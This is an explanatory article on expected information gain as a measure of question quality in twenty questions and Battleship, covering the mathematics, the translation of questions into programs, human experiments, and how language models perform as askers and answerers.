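# Expected information gain of language models' questions in twenty questions and Battleship

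## The two games and how a question earns a score

Expected information gain (EIG) measures, in bits, how much a person can expect to learn from asking a question. Anyone who knows what the asker believes can calculate it before hearing the answer. Psychologists have long used it to judge the questions that children and adults ask in guessing games. Since 2023, computer scientists have applied it to language models, often in the same two games, twenty questions and a version of Battleship in which a player may ask about the board as well as fire at it.

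### The rules

In twenty questions, a parlour game played since at least the 1780s, one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it by asking at most twenty yes-or-no questions. The object may be anything, or anything within an agreed category. If every question halved the number of possible objects, twenty truthful answers would be enough to identify one object out of 1,048,576.

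Psychologists usually give the asker a list of candidates, and many computer scientists have copied them. Bertolazzi, Mazzaccara and colleagues (2023), in *ChatGPT’s Information Seeking Strategy*, supplied 8 or 16 candidates. Mazzaccara, Testoni and Bernardi (2024), in *Learning to Ask Informative Questions*, also start from a fixed set, and count a game as successful only if the asker reaches the target within twenty questions. *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (2025) restricts the parlour game to animals and, to save on computing, to ten questions. A list gives everybody the same set of possibilities, which somebody would otherwise have to choose before any question could be scored.

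In ordinary Battleship, players try to sink ships hidden on a grid by calling out squares. Rothe, Lake and Gureckis (2018), in *Do People Ask Good Questions?*, adapted the game to study questions. Their board is a 6×6 grid with a blue, a red and a purple ship, each one tile wide and two to four tiles long, placed horizontally or vertically without overlap. These rules allow about 1.6 million boards. The player sees a board with some tiles turned over and types one question in everyday English. The answer must be a single piece of information, such as a number, a word or a coordinate, so "How many tiles is the blue ship?" is allowed but "Where is the red ship?" is not. Play on that board ends after the question, and the next board appears.

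In *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?*, Grand, Pepe and colleagues (2025) turned this into a complete game for two teammates, called Collaborative Battleship. The asker, or Captain, starts from a blank 8×8 board that hides four ships of two to five tiles. The answerer, or Spotter, sees the whole board but may reply only "yes" or "no". On each turn the Captain either asks a question or fires at a tile, within a budget of 15 questions and 40 shots, and the pair wins if every ship sinks before the shots run out. Answers are limited to yes or no because the human players earned money for hits, and under the older rules a Captain might have found a way to ask for all the coordinates at once.

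A language model is a computer program that has learned from a large amount of text to continue any text it receives with plausible next words. To make it the asker, researchers give it the rules and the current state of the game as text. After it writes a question, they add the answer to that text and request another question. The instructions in both games steer the model towards informative questions. In Collaborative Battleship, the text includes the board as a grid of numbers, with −1 for each hidden tile, and a request for the yes/no question that will yield the most information about the remaining ships. In twenty questions, Bertolazzi and colleagues told their model to use as few questions as possible.

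### Entropy and expected information gain

A hypothesis is one possibility for what is hidden, which is an animal in twenty questions and a full arrangement of ships in Battleship. The prior is the probability the asker gives each hypothesis before the next question. These probabilities may be equal, or they may be unequal, as in Rothe and colleagues' example of someone who thinks their lost car keys are twice as likely to be in the office as in the kitchen. After each answer, the asker uses Bayes' rule to update the prior to a posterior, which becomes the prior for the next question. If the answerer always tells the truth, the asker can do this by removing every hypothesis that contradicts the answer and scaling up the rest until the probabilities again add to one.

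Entropy measures how uncertain a belief is:

H = −Σ p(h) log₂ p(h)

The sum runs over all hypotheses h, and p(h) is the probability of h. Entropy is zero when a single hypothesis has all the probability. For N equally likely hypotheses, it is log₂ N bits, so a fair coin toss has one bit of entropy, and each further bit doubles the number of equally likely possibilities.

Since the asker does not yet know the answer, the score has to be an average over the answers that might come back, with each one weighted by its probability:

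EIG(x) = H(prior) − Σ P(a) × H(posterior after a)

Here x is the question and a ranges over its possible answers. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) applies the measure to twenty questions and identifies it as the mutual information between the hidden target and the answer, which is how much learning either one would reveal about the other.

For a truthful yes/no answer the formula shrinks a good deal. Let p be the probability of "yes", that is, the total prior probability of the hypotheses for which "yes" is the true reply. After a "yes", each surviving hypothesis goes from p(h) to p(h)/p. Put that into the entropy formula, multiply by p, and the result is

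p × H(posterior after "yes") = −Σ p(h) log₂ p(h) + p log₂ p

with the sum over the "yes" hypotheses only. The "no" side has the same form, with 1 − p in place of p. Add the two sides together and the sums over hypotheses join up into H(prior), which cancels against the first term of the EIG. What remains is

EIG = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

This is the binary entropy of p, or in other words the asker's uncertainty about which answer is coming. It is zero when the answer is certain and reaches its maximum of 1 bit when "yes" and "no" are equally likely. Nothing else about the game enters into it. A question about ships and a question about animals earn the same score if they have the same chance of a "yes". (An answerer who sometimes makes mistakes lowers the maximum.)

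Only yes/no questions are limited to 1 bit. A question with k possible answers can earn up to log₂ k bits, so "How many tiles is the blue ship?", with three possible lengths, can earn up to 1.58 bits. Grand, Pepe and colleagues (2024), in *Loose LIPS Sink Ships*, mention the location of the red ship's top-left corner as worth asking for, and that question can score far above 1 bit because the answer could be any of many tiles. An average of 1.2 bits is therefore possible on Rothe's boards but not in Collaborative Battleship, so raw scores from the two are not comparable.

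### Eight animals

If a list has four mammals (dog, cat, horse, cow) and four birds (owl, duck, robin, penguin), all equally likely, the entropy is log₂ 8, or 3 bits. "Is it a mammal?" leaves four animals whether the answer is yes or no. That is 2 bits of uncertainty, so the question's expected information gain is 1 bit.

"Is it the dog?" is riskier. One time in eight the answer is "yes" and no uncertainty remains. The other seven times, seven animals remain, which leaves log₂ 7 = 2.81 bits of uncertainty. The average remaining uncertainty is therefore 7/8 × 2.81 = 2.46 bits, and the question earns 3 − 2.46 = 0.54 bits. The binary entropy of 1/8 gives the same figure with less work.

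Suppose instead that the asker has good reason to expect the dog, perhaps because the answerer talks about dogs all day. The dog now has a prior of 1/2, and the other seven animals have 1/14 each. "Is it the dog?" has an even chance of a "yes" and earns the full 1 bit. "Is it a mammal?" has a 10 in 14 chance of a "yes", so its score falls.

| Question | All eight equally likely | Dog has a prior of one half |
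|---|---|---|
| Is it a mammal? | 1 bit | 0.86 bits |
| Is it the dog? | 0.54 bits | 1 bit |
| Is it the owl? | 0.54 bits | 0.37 bits |
| Is it an animal? | 0 bits | 0 bits |

The wording of the questions is the same in both columns. Only the probabilities have changed, and they alone decide the score.

The second column also shows why the word "expected" matters. With the dog at one half, the entropy before the question is 2.40 bits. If the answer is "no", seven equally likely animals remain and the entropy rises to 2.81 bits, so the asker is less sure than before. A "yes" would reduce the entropy to zero. The average over the two answers is 1.40 bits, exactly 1 bit below the start. EIG is this average reduction, so a question can have a high EIG and still get an answer that leaves the asker less sure.

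The question "Is it an animal?" is redundant because its answer follows from what the asker already knows, so it scores zero under any prior. A question can also become redundant during play, as "Does it have fur?" does once the asker knows that the animal is a bird.

One bit is a third of the remaining uncertainty when eight equally likely animals are left, but all of it when two are left. To compare early turns with late ones, *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* therefore divides each question's EIG by the entropy at that turn.

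### Constraint-seeking and hypothesis-scanning questions

Psychologists had a simpler way of sorting questions, which dates from Mosher and Hornsby's 1966 work with children. A constraint-seeking question is about a property that several hypotheses share, such as "Is it a mammal?" A hypothesis-scanning question names a single hypothesis, such as "Is it the dog?" Younger children tend to guess candidates one by one, while older children and adults look for a category that divides the candidates. Researchers came to treat constraint-seeking questions as better.

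On a long list of equally likely candidates, asking about a shared property usually earns more than naming a single candidate, which is called hypothesis-scanning. Naming one animal out of eight earns 0.54 bits, and naming one out of sixteen earns only 0.34. The advantage disappears as the list gets shorter. In an example of ideal play from Bertolazzi and colleagues, the asker starts with eight candidates, learns that the target is not a weapon and then that it is sweet, and asks whether it is the watermelon. This third question is hypothesis-scanning, but it earns a full bit, the most a yes/no question can, because only two candidates are left. The answer is no, so the asker names the mulberry, the only remaining candidate. The game requires this final guess, but it earns nothing because the target is already known.

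A question's form can also make it seem more informative than it is. "Does it bark?" looks like a constraint-seeking question, but if the dog is the only animal on the list that barks, the question divides the list exactly as "Is it the dog?" does and earns the same score. Bertolazzi and colleagues call such questions pseudo-constraint-seeking and, for simplicity, leave them out of their main count.

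In the overview *Information Search, Ecological and Active Learning Research with Children*, MPRG iSearch, a Max Planck research group in Berlin, points out that a question's type does not always indicate how informative it is, and recommends measuring informativeness with EIG. The group's own experiments suggest that children take this difference into account, since five-, seven- and ten-year-olds all used different types of question depending on how likely the various hypotheses were. When one hypothesis is clearly the most likely, it is sensible for a child to ask about it directly, but scoring by question type would count that against the child.

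### Questions as experiments

The entropy in these formulas comes from Claude Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948). In *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment* (1956), the statistician Dennis Lindley used Shannon's ideas to measure how much information an experiment provides, given what the experimenter already knew. He applied the measure to designing experiments meant to gain knowledge about the world rather than to reach a decision. A question in a guessing game is a small experiment of this sort, with the answer as its result. Choosing the question with the highest expected value under one's current beliefs is optimal experimental design, or Bayesian experimental design when the beliefs follow Bayes' rule. Grand and colleagues describe the Captain's task in these terms.

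As in Lindley's work, EIG measures only the knowledge a question is expected to provide, although the asker in these games usually wants to win as well. Rothe and colleagues point out that "How many tiles are occupied by ships?" has a high EIG because each possible total rules out many boards, but the answer does little to help a player who must then say the colour of each tile.

They also explain that an exact calculation would require the asker to go through every hypothesis for every possible answer to every question worth considering, and there is no obvious limit to the questions one could ask in ordinary language. People don't do this in casual play. Someone who opens with "Is it a mammal?" may have weighed up the possibilities or may just remember that people often ask it. When the eight animals are equally likely, both approaches lead to the same question and gain the same 1 bit.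 Even when the dog has a probability of one half, asking the question out of habit yields only 0.14 bits less than the best question available.

Language models were trained on many questions of that sort, which makes their scores hard to interpret. The early evidence was also narrow. *Do Reasoning Models Ask Better Questions?* (2026) notes that two of the earlier studies of twenty questions each tested a single model, and that neither examined whether a model asks better questions if it first reasons step by step in writing. How well do language models and people score in these games? When a model's questions score highly, is it choosing them from the probabilities, as an optimal experimenter would, or repeating kinds of question that are common in human text and happen to be informative?

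## Turning a Battleship question into a number

Researchers use a computer to score a Battleship question because more than a million boards may still be possible. They first translate the question from English into a small program that takes a board and returns the answer. They then run the program on every board that is still possible, group the boards by answer, and calculate the expected information gain from the sizes of the groups.

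### One question from start to finish

Take "How many tiles is the blue ship?" Rothe, Lake and Gureckis (2017), in *Question Asking as Program Generation*, write it as

`(size Blue)`

Given a board, this program counts the blue tiles and returns 2, 3 or 4.

In a made-up example, the visible tiles leave 1,000 equally likely boards. The computer runs `(size Blue)` on each board and gets 2 on 500 of them, 3 on 300 and 4 on 200. Before the question, the asker's uncertainty is log₂ 1,000, or 9.97 bits. Afterwards it is 8.97 bits if the answer is 2, 8.23 if it is 3 and 7.64 if it is 4, for a weighted average of 8.48. The question's expected information gain is the difference, 1.49 bits.

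There is a quicker way to get the same number. A truthful answerer has only one possible reply on each board, so the EIG equals the entropy of the reply:

EIG = −Σ P(a) log₂ P(a) = 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 1.74 + 0.2 × 2.32 = 1.49 bits

With two groups instead of three, this calculation gives the binary entropy used in the animal example. "Is the blue ship 2 tiles long?", or `(== (size Blue) 2)`, splits the boards into two groups of 500, so its expected information gain is 1 bit. The question with three groups gained 0.49 bits more because it also distinguished a ship of three tiles from a ship of four.

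The score does not depend on how the question is worded. "How long is the blue ship?" and "How many squares long is the blue ship?" become the same program and get the same score. Clumsy wording or misspelling does not lower the score, provided that whoever translates the question understands it.

### A language built for one game

The 2017 language is written like LISP, a programming language that puts expressions in nested brackets. The first item in each pair of brackets is a function, and the rest are its inputs. For example, `(> (size Red) (size Blue))` finds the lengths of the red and blue ships, then checks whether the red one is longer.

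A set of rewriting rules determines which programs are legal. Every program starts as a symbol for "answer", which can become a yes/no, a number, a colour, an orientation or a location. To build the question about the red ship's length, one rule turns "answer" into "number", a second turns "number" into `(size S)`, where S is any ship, and a third turns S into Red. Some functions are specific to Battleship, such as the one that checks whether two ships touch. Others are general-purpose, such as addition, "and", "or", and an instruction to repeat an operation for each ship. The program for "Are all the ships the same size?" uses that instruction to collect the three ships' lengths, then checks that they match.

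Rothe and colleagues built the rules for a statistical model of which questions people ask, and the rules can express all 605 questions they had collected from people. The rules also allow uninformative programs, such as `(> (size Blue) (size Blue))`, which tests whether the blue ship is longer than itself. It returns "no" on every board, so all the boards fall into one group and the EIG is zero.

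Translating questions into programs by hand is slow. For their 2018 experiments, Rothe and colleagues wrote a function for each kind of question themselves. In *Loose LIPS Sink Ships*, Grand and colleagues had a language model write the programs. They showed it the rules of the game and twelve example questions, each with its program, followed by the new question. Automating the translation let them score 100 questions per board from each model they tested.

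### Python functions

For Collaborative Battleship, Grand and colleagues dropped the special language and had models write their programs in Python, a general-purpose programming language. Python can express more than the older language could, and they found it easier for language models to produce. Since the answerer in this game may only say "yes" or "no", every program has to return one or the other. Without its comments and intermediate steps, the program for "Does E7 have a part of a ship?" is very short:

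```python
def answer(true_board, partial_board):
    return true_board[4, 6] != 0
```

Python counts from zero, so row E has index 4 and column 7 has index 6. A zero on the board means water, and any other number means a ship.

The function receives both the full board and the Captain's partial view because many questions are about what remains hidden. A Captain who has already found a ship in row A and asks "Are there any ships in Row A?" presumably wants to know about other ships. The model's instructions therefore call for a "yes" only if row A has ship tiles that the Captain has not yet seen, which the program checks by comparing the two boards.

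The instructions also tell the model to write a function that works on any board. Otherwise, a model that can see the ships could write a function that always returns "yes" because that is the correct answer for the board it sees. The function would also return "yes" on every other board, so a good question would score zero.

### Which boards, and how much each one counts

On the 6×6 grid, a computer can go through all roughly 1.6 million boards, or only those that match the visible tiles. The calculation also needs a probability for each board. Rothe and colleagues treat every combination of ship lengths as equally likely, and within each combination, every arrangement of the ships as equally likely. *Loose LIPS Sink Ships* treats every board that matches the visible tiles as equally likely.

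The second prior sounds similar to the first but favours short ships, because they fit in more places. On an empty 6×6 grid, a ship of two tiles has 60 possible positions and a ship of four tiles has 36. On the fifteenth of the 18 boards that both papers use, "How many tiles is the red ship?" has an expected information gain of 1.45 bits in the first paper and 1.27 in the second, and the different priors are the obvious reason for the gap. A difference this small between two papers may therefore have nothing to do with the quality of the questions.

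The 8×8 grid with four ships allows about 2³⁰ boards, a little over a billion. Grand and colleagues say that a computer could list them all, but running a program on each one for every question under consideration would take too long. They use a sample of boards instead, and keep it up to date with a method called sequential Monte Carlo:

1. At the start, the computer draws N boards at random from the prior and gives each a weight of 1/N.
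2. To score a question, it runs the program on the sampled boards and adds up the weights of those that return "yes". The total is its estimate of p, the probability of a "yes".
3. When the answer arrives, it changes the weights.
4. Each turn, it draws a new sample from the old one in proportion to the weights. Boards that have become likely tend to appear several times and unlikely ones tend to disappear, so the computer wastes little effort on them.

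Step 3 would be simple if the answerer never made mistakes, since every board that disagreed with the answer could go. But the answerer might misread the board or misunderstand the question. The method therefore assumes that each answer has a probability ε of being the wrong way round, where ε is between 0 and ½. If w(s) is the weight of board s, the new weight is

w(s) × (1 − ε) if the program returns the answer that the Captain heard

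w(s) × ε if it returns the other answer

The computer then divides all the weights by their total so that they again add up to one. If two boards had equal weights and an answer agrees with only one of them, that board now has nine times the weight of the other when ε = 0.1. The other board keeps some weight, which later answers can increase. A shot, however, reveals the tile itself, so a board that has water where the Captain has just hit a ship is ruled out whatever ε is.

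Each score is an estimate because it is computed from a sample of boards. If the answer to a question is "yes" on only a tiny share of the possible boards, the sample may contain none of them, and the question will score zero even though its true value is slightly above zero.

### The score when the answerer makes mistakes

Mistakes also reduce how much a question can be expected to reveal. To calculate by how much, it helps to turn the problem around. Because EIG is mutual information, it also measures how much knowing the board would reveal about the answer:

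EIG = H(answer) − H(answer, given the board)

The Captain hears "yes" either when the true answer is "yes" and the answerer gets it right, which has probability p(1 − ε), or when the true answer is "no" and the answerer gets it wrong, which has probability (1 − p)ε. These sum to ε + (1 − 2ε)p, so the first term is the binary entropy of that sum.

For the second term, imagine somebody who knows the whole board. This person knows the correct answer and is unsure only whether the answerer will make a mistake. That uncertainty is H_b(ε), where H_b stands for binary entropy, and it is the same for every board. Subtracting it gives the formula that Grand and colleagues use:

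EIG = H_b(ε + (1 − 2ε)p) − H_b(ε)

With ε = 0, it becomes H_b(p), the score for a truthful answerer.

They set ε to 0.1, for which H_b(ε) is 0.469 bits. If a quarter of the weight is on boards where the answer is "yes", the Captain hears "yes" with probability 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.3. The binary entropy of 0.3 is 0.881 bits, so the question's expected information gain is 0.881 − 0.469 = 0.412 bits.

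| True probability of "yes" (p) | Probability of hearing "yes" | EIG with a truthful answerer | EIG with ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 1 bit | 0.531 bits |
| 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.811 bits | 0.412 bits |
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.469 bits | 0.211 bits |

The highest expected information gain a question can have is 0.531 bits, so a Captain who asks perfect questions all game will average 0.531. The uncertainty about a yes/no answer is at most 1 bit, and 0.469 bits of it always come from the answerer's possible mistakes, which carry no information about the ships.

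The caption of the table with the Captains' results gives ε = 1.0, which must be a misprint for 0.1. The text uses 0.1, and 1.0 is outside the permitted range. The same caption also puts the ceiling at about 0.531, whereas ε = 1 would give a ceiling of one bit, because a Captain who knew that every answer was wrong would learn as much as from answers that were always right.

The choice of 0.1 affects every score. Grand and colleagues based it on the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5, which played the answerer in every game where a model was Captain. On a separate test, GPT-5 got 6 percent of answers wrong when it reasoned before writing a program. If they had used 0.06, the highest possible score would have been 0.673 bits.

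The formula can also give a repeated question a positive score. Suppose a Captain asks a question with an even chance of a "yes", hears "yes", and asks it again. With a truthful answerer, the second question would score zero. With ε = 0.1, the Captain is only 90 percent sure of the first answer, so the second question scores 0.211 bits. In this model, only the visible tiles and the rules of the game can make the Captain completely certain of anything. Counting questions with zero EIG will therefore detect questions about visible tiles, but it may miss repeated questions. The formula also overestimates the value of repeating a question because it treats errors as independent, whereas an answerer who misunderstood the question the first time will probably misunderstand it again.

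### Why open answers have their own scale

For the fifteenth board, Rothe and colleagues report an expected information gain of 4.09 bits for "At what location is the top left part of the red ship?" and 1.45 bits for the question about the same ship's length. The grid has 36 tiles, so a question about a location can yield at most log₂ 36, or 5.17 bits. A yes/no question yields at most 1 bit, so it would take more than four to gain 4.09 bits, even with a truthful answerer. If the answerer's errors reduced the yield to 0.531 bits per question, it would take nearly eight.

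Some open questions are very informative but awkward to answer. Rothe and colleagues mention a program that adds the length of the red ship, ten times the length of the blue ship and a hundred times the length of the purple ship. The digits of the answer, such as 342, give all three lengths. If every combination of lengths is equally likely, the expected information gain is 4.75 bits.

So a score is hard to interpret without the rules behind it. Half a bit is a poor score for a yes/no question to a truthful answerer, because it means that one answer has a probability of about 89 percent. In Collaborative Battleship, half a bit is 94 percent of the maximum, and the less likely answer has a probability of about 37 percent. For a single yes/no question, we can calculate p from the score and then use p to calculate the question's score with a truthful answerer. This does not work for open questions,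 and it does not work for an average over many questions because the formula is nonlinear and different mixtures of questions can have the same average.

### Where the translation fails

Some questions never get a score. Of the 720 questions people typed in the 2018 experiments, Rothe and colleagues discarded 13 percent because they were ambiguous or broke the rules, and another 3 percent as too hard to compute. One of the hard ones asked whether the purple ship was longer than the part already visible. Its meaning depends on what the player can see as well as on where the ships are, but the researchers' functions took only the ships' locations as input.

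Some questions that language models write can't be scored because they don't translate into programs. In *Loose LIPS Sink Ships*, 88 percent of GPT-4's questions became working programs when it had seen examples of human questions, compared with 40 percent when it hadn't. CodeLlama, a smaller model, reached 75 percent with examples. A clever but unusual question can fail as easily as a bad one if the special language can't express it.

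It is worse when a translation runs but is wrong, because the resulting number looks like any other. CodeLlama asked "Is there a ship at 2E?" about one board, and the translation was `(color 2E)`. That program returns the tile's colour, so it distinguishes between red, blue and purple ships as well as water. It scored 1.07 bits, and the mistake is easy to spot only because no yes/no question can score more than 1. In the same paper, "What is the location of one red tile?" became a request for the top left red tile, although the original question lets the answerer choose any red tile.

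Python programs can go wrong too, and Grand and colleagues print several examples. One Captain asked about "any parts of an undiscovered boat in Row e?", and the program checked column 5. Before the Captain has fired any shots, this error would not change the score, since row E and column 5 are equally likely to contain a ship. After a few shots, the two can score very differently. Another Captain asked whether any horizontal ships were left, then asked "is it in either row c or e?" The program for the second question ignored the rows and repeated the check for remaining horizontal ships.

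In other cases, the right program is unclear. For "Is red close to green?", the program checked whether the two ships were touching. The human answerer said "no", but the researchers who later labelled the answers all said "yes". In another game, a Captain asked whether there was a ship "on or before c6 or d6", heard "yes", missed several times and accused the answerer of lying. The answerer later explained that A2 comes before C6. The program checked only the first six tiles of row C or row D, so a ship at A2 would not have counted.

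Questions like these are common in real conversation. Grand and colleagues labelled 931 questions from their human games and found that 41 percent were vague, ambiguous, or dependent on something earlier in the game. They used all 931 to test how well 15 language models could play the answerer, in a benchmark called SpotterQA. Each model answered directly, after reasoning step by step, by writing a program, or by reasoning and then writing a program. On average, models were 13.2 percentage points more accurate when they wrote a program than when they answered directly, and 14.7 points more accurate when they reasoned before writing the program.

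| Answerer | All questions, answering directly | All questions, reasoning and program | Simple questions, reasoning and program | Other questions, reasoning and program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | 86.8% | 94.4% | 97.7% | 89.7% |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 92.4% | 94.0% | 98.0% | 88.2% |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 75.2% | 90.9% | 95.9% | 83.8% |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 67.7% | 88.8% | 95.3% | 79.4% |
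| Llama 4 Scout (Meta) | 62.2% | 78.4% | 86.4% | 66.8% |

The people who answered the questions were right 92.5 percent of the time, with almost no difference between simple questions (92.8 percent) and the rest (91.9 percent).

These results are the best available evidence on how often translation goes wrong, because a model that answers by program can only be as accurate as its program. GPT-5's programs gave the wrong answer to only 2 percent of simple questions, and about four-fifths of all its mistakes were on other kinds of question. Llama 4 Scout, a weaker translator, got a third of those other questions wrong.

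The rate of mistranslation is probably higher than the rate of wrong answers, since a wrong program can still give the right answer by luck. If GPT-5's wrong programs gave the right answer half the time by chance, its 6 percent of wrong answers would imply that about 12 percent of its programs were wrong. But some of those mistakes are reasonable readings of vague questions that the researchers read differently.

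The value of ε is meant to cover both translation errors and the answerer's mistakes, but it is the same for every question. It lowers the expected information gain of "Does E7 have a part of a ship?" and "Is red close to green?" equally, although the second is far more likely to be misunderstood. Grand and colleagues suggest estimating ε separately for each answerer, which would help with careless answerers but not with vague questions.

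These problems probably lower people's scores more than the models'. One human Captain typed "upper yes, lower no", which scored 0.48 bits and makes sense only as a private code for naming half the board. GPT-4o, in a typical question, asked whether any part of a ship was in rows F or G and columns 1 to 4. Models are sometimes unclear too, as when GPT-4o asked about "rows E1-H4", but they seldom rely on what their partner remembers from two turns ago.

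## How informative people's questions are

Adults playing Battleship tend to ask useful questions but rarely the most useful ones. They are much better at recognising a good question than at thinking of one. Rothe, Lake and Gureckis reported this difference from two experiments in *Asking and evaluating natural language questions* (2016), and their 2018 paper adds a third experiment and a fuller analysis.

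### Composing a question

In the 2018 paper by Rothe and colleagues, 40 adults recruited online first practised on five rounds of a one-player game, clicking on tiles to reveal them and then guessing the colours of the rest. They then saw 18 partly revealed boards and typed one question about each. Players earned 20 cents for each question that followed the rules, however informative it was. The researchers decided against paying for quality because players would then have had to guess what an experimenter thinks a good question is.

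Nearly half of the 605 questions that the researchers could score were about the length of a ship.

| What the question is about | Example | Number asked |
|---|---|---|
| Length of ships | How many tiles is the red ship? | 289 |
| Direction of ships | Is the blue ship horizontal? | 116 |
| A single tile | Is there a ship at 4C? | 79 |
| Where part of a ship is | At what location is the top left part of the purple ship? | 47 |
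| A row, column or half of the board | Is there any ship in row 3? | 45 |
| Ships that touch | Do the red ship and the blue ship touch? | 29 |

Only 19 of the 605 questions people asked had an expected information gain (EIG) of zero. Questions about a single tile, the only kind that ordinary Battleship allows, averaged 0.75 bits, and all the others averaged 1.26. People also adapted their questions to the board. When the researchers randomly reassigned the questions to boards, the average EIG fell in all 100 repetitions. It would not have fallen if people had asked the same question on every board, such as the length of the red ship.

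On all 18 boards, the scores clustered in the middle of the range, well below the best question anyone had asked. Asking about one ship's length can yield at most 1.58 bits, while asking where the top left part of a ship is can yield more than 4. Only 28 of the 605 questions asked for a top left part. On the fourth board, four people asked for the top left part of the purple ship, a question the researchers say they had not thought of.

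Questions with higher EIG were hardly more common than others, although they should be if people chose questions by EIG, even roughly. The correlation between a question's EIG and the number of people who asked it was 0.16 on average, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. In their 2017 paper, Rothe and colleagues write that there is no correlation, which slightly overstates the result, since the 95 percent interval in the later paper runs from 0.08 to 0.23.

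### Judging other people's questions

People were good at judging how informative questions were when they didn't have to come up with them. Rothe and colleagues showed the same 18 boards to 45 other adults, who ranked six questions from the first experiment for each board from best to worst. The correlation between a question's average rank and its EIG was 0.89. For the same questions, the correlation between EIG and how often people had come up with them was −0.04.

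A further 41 adults did the ranking with money at stake. They received the answer to the question they had ranked first, guessed the colours of the hidden tiles, and earned 10 cents for each correct tile on one board drawn by lottery. The correlation with EIG was 0.87, so the incentive made little difference. (The 2016 paper gives 0.70 for what appears to be the same experiment. It reports a plain average over the boards, whereas the later paper uses a Bayesian estimate, which may give less weight to a few boards where people and the calculation disagreed.)

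The ranking task was made easier, though, by how the researchers chose the questions. They picked each set of six to differ as much as possible in EIG and popularity, and telling a very good question from a poor one is easier than choosing among several good ones. The correlation almost disappeared on the seventh board, for which nobody had written a high-scoring question.

To explain why people did not ask the best questions, Rothe and colleagues suggest that composing a question means searching an almost endless set of possibilities, and that people may stop once they find a question that is good enough. They invite sceptical readers to invent a better question than the ones printed in the paper. They doubt that people were lazy, because the pay worked in much the same way when people composed questions as in the first ranking experiment. They also doubt that people were unsure which questions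 were allowed, because they gave simple instructions, checked that people understood the game, and repeatedly reminded them which kinds of answer they could ask for.

People's judgements also change sensibly with their goal. Rothe, Lake and Gureckis (2019), in *Asking goal-oriented questions and learning from answers*, gave 40 adults a particular goal for each board and again had them rank six questions. "Is the purple ship horizontal?" ranked first when the goal was to find each ship's direction and very low when it was to find each ship's size. People's rankings had a correlation of 0.84 with EIG for the goal alone, which counts only the uncertainty relevant to that goal, compared with 0.42 for ordinary EIG, which covers the whole board.

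People were worse at taking an earlier answer into account. Another 40 adults read a question and its answer before ranking six possible follow-ups. Their rankings correlated with EIG at 0.71, but the correlation was still 0.60 when Rothe and colleagues left the earlier answer out of the calculation. The researchers estimated that nine people took full account of the answer, seven ignored it and 24 were in between. Most questions in a complete game are follow-ups, so the high correlations for single questions probably overstate slightly how well people choose questions in a full game.

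### Predicting which questions people ask

If EIG explains so little about which questions people ask, something else must explain more. In 2017, Rothe and colleagues built a statistical model to find out what. It gives a probability to every program in their Battleship language, where each program stands for one question. The calculation starts with the question's energy, a weighted sum of its features:

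E(x) = θ₁f₁(x) + θ₂f₂(x) + … + θ_K f_K(x)

Here x is the question, each f is a feature and each θ is its weight. The energy then determines the probability that somebody asks the question:

p(x) = exp(−E(x)) / Z

Z is the sum of exp(−E) over all programs with up to 100 functions, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. Questions with lower energy are more likely. Statisticians call this a log-linear model because the logarithm of the probability is a weighted sum plus a constant.

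Two of the features measure how informative a question is: its EIG, and whether that EIG is zero. A third is the program's complexity, −log q(x), where q(x) is the probability of producing the program x by applying the language's rewriting rules at random. Each extra rule lowers q(x), so longer programs count as more complex. Four more features record whether the answer is a yes/no, a number, a colour or a location. The last records whether the program refers to the board, since the language also allows programs that don't, such as 1 + 1.

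The researchers chose the weights that made people's actual questions most probable. They fitted the model to 15 boards, tested it on a sixteenth, and repeated this until every board had served as the test. They left out two boards that allowed too many arrangements of ships. They then repeated the whole procedure three times, leaving out either informativeness, complexity or answer type each time.

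| Version of the model | Log-likelihood on unseen boards | Rank correlation with how often people asked |
|---|---|---|
| All features | −1400 | 0.64 |
| Without informativeness | −1465 | 0.65 |
| Without complexity | −22,993 | −0.36 |
| Without answer type | −1419 | 0.55 |

The log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the questions people asked, so a number closer to zero is better. Removing the complexity penalty makes the predictions far worse, because the language contains many more long programs than short ones, and without the penalty most of the probability goes to long programs that nobody would ask. Rewarding EIG adds to the problem, because some of the highest-scoring programs are odd ones, such as the program that encodes three ship lengths in one number. The large gap in log-likelihood therefore reflects the language as much as people's preference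 for short questions. Among the questions people did ask, the number of words had almost no correlation with popularity (0.04).

Removing informativeness worsens the model's fit far less. The log-likelihood drops by 65, and the rank correlation does not drop. Even the drop in log-likelihood is a little uncertain, because Z is too large to calculate exactly. When the researchers re-estimated Z by resampling, the full model did better than the version without informativeness in only 81 percent of the samples.

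These results are compatible because they measure different things. The rank correlation only compares questions that somebody asked, and EIG seems to add nothing to predicting how popular each of those is. The log-likelihood also depends on how much probability the model assigns to questions that nobody asked. Informativeness may therefore help mostly by excluding useless questions, such as whether the blue ship is longer than itself. The rank correlations are rough because many questions occur only once, but they suggest that a model can predict people's favourite questions fairly well without computing their EIG.

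### Old questions on new boards

The log-linear model treats each board independently of earlier ones, but people find it easier to think of a question they saw a few minutes ago than a new one. In *Where Questions Come From*, Liquin and Gureckis (2022) used question templates, which are reusable forms with a slot to fill, to test how much people rely on questions they have recently seen.

An experiment with 107 adults had three groups. The first group ranked questions made from three templates: where the bottom right part of a certain ship is, how many ships have a certain length, and whether any ships touch. The second ranked questions made from three other templates: how many tiles in a certain row contain ships, how many ships are horizontal, and whether two particular ships are parallel. Both groups did this on six boards and then wrote their own questions for ten new boards. The third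 group wrote questions before seeing any templates.

People who had seen the first set of templates used them in 47 percent of their later questions, and people who had seen the second set used those in 38 percent. Both groups used their own set far more often than the other participants did. Only 17 percent of the reused questions matched an earlier one in both meaning and wording, so people were not just copying. They may also have built new questions from pieces of the old ones, but the difference from the group without prior exposure was too small to be sure of.

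Liquin and Gureckis chose the ten boards so that the first set of templates was more informative on some boards and the second set was more informative on the others. A careful player would reuse a template mainly on boards where its questions were still worth asking.

| Templates seen | Boards | Questions that reused a template | Average EIG of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| First set | Where the templates were good | 62% | 1.18 bits |
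| First set | Where the templates were poor | 32% | 1.05 bits |
| Second set | Where the templates were good | 40% | 1.05 bits |
| Second set | Where the templates were poor | 35% | 0.92 bits |

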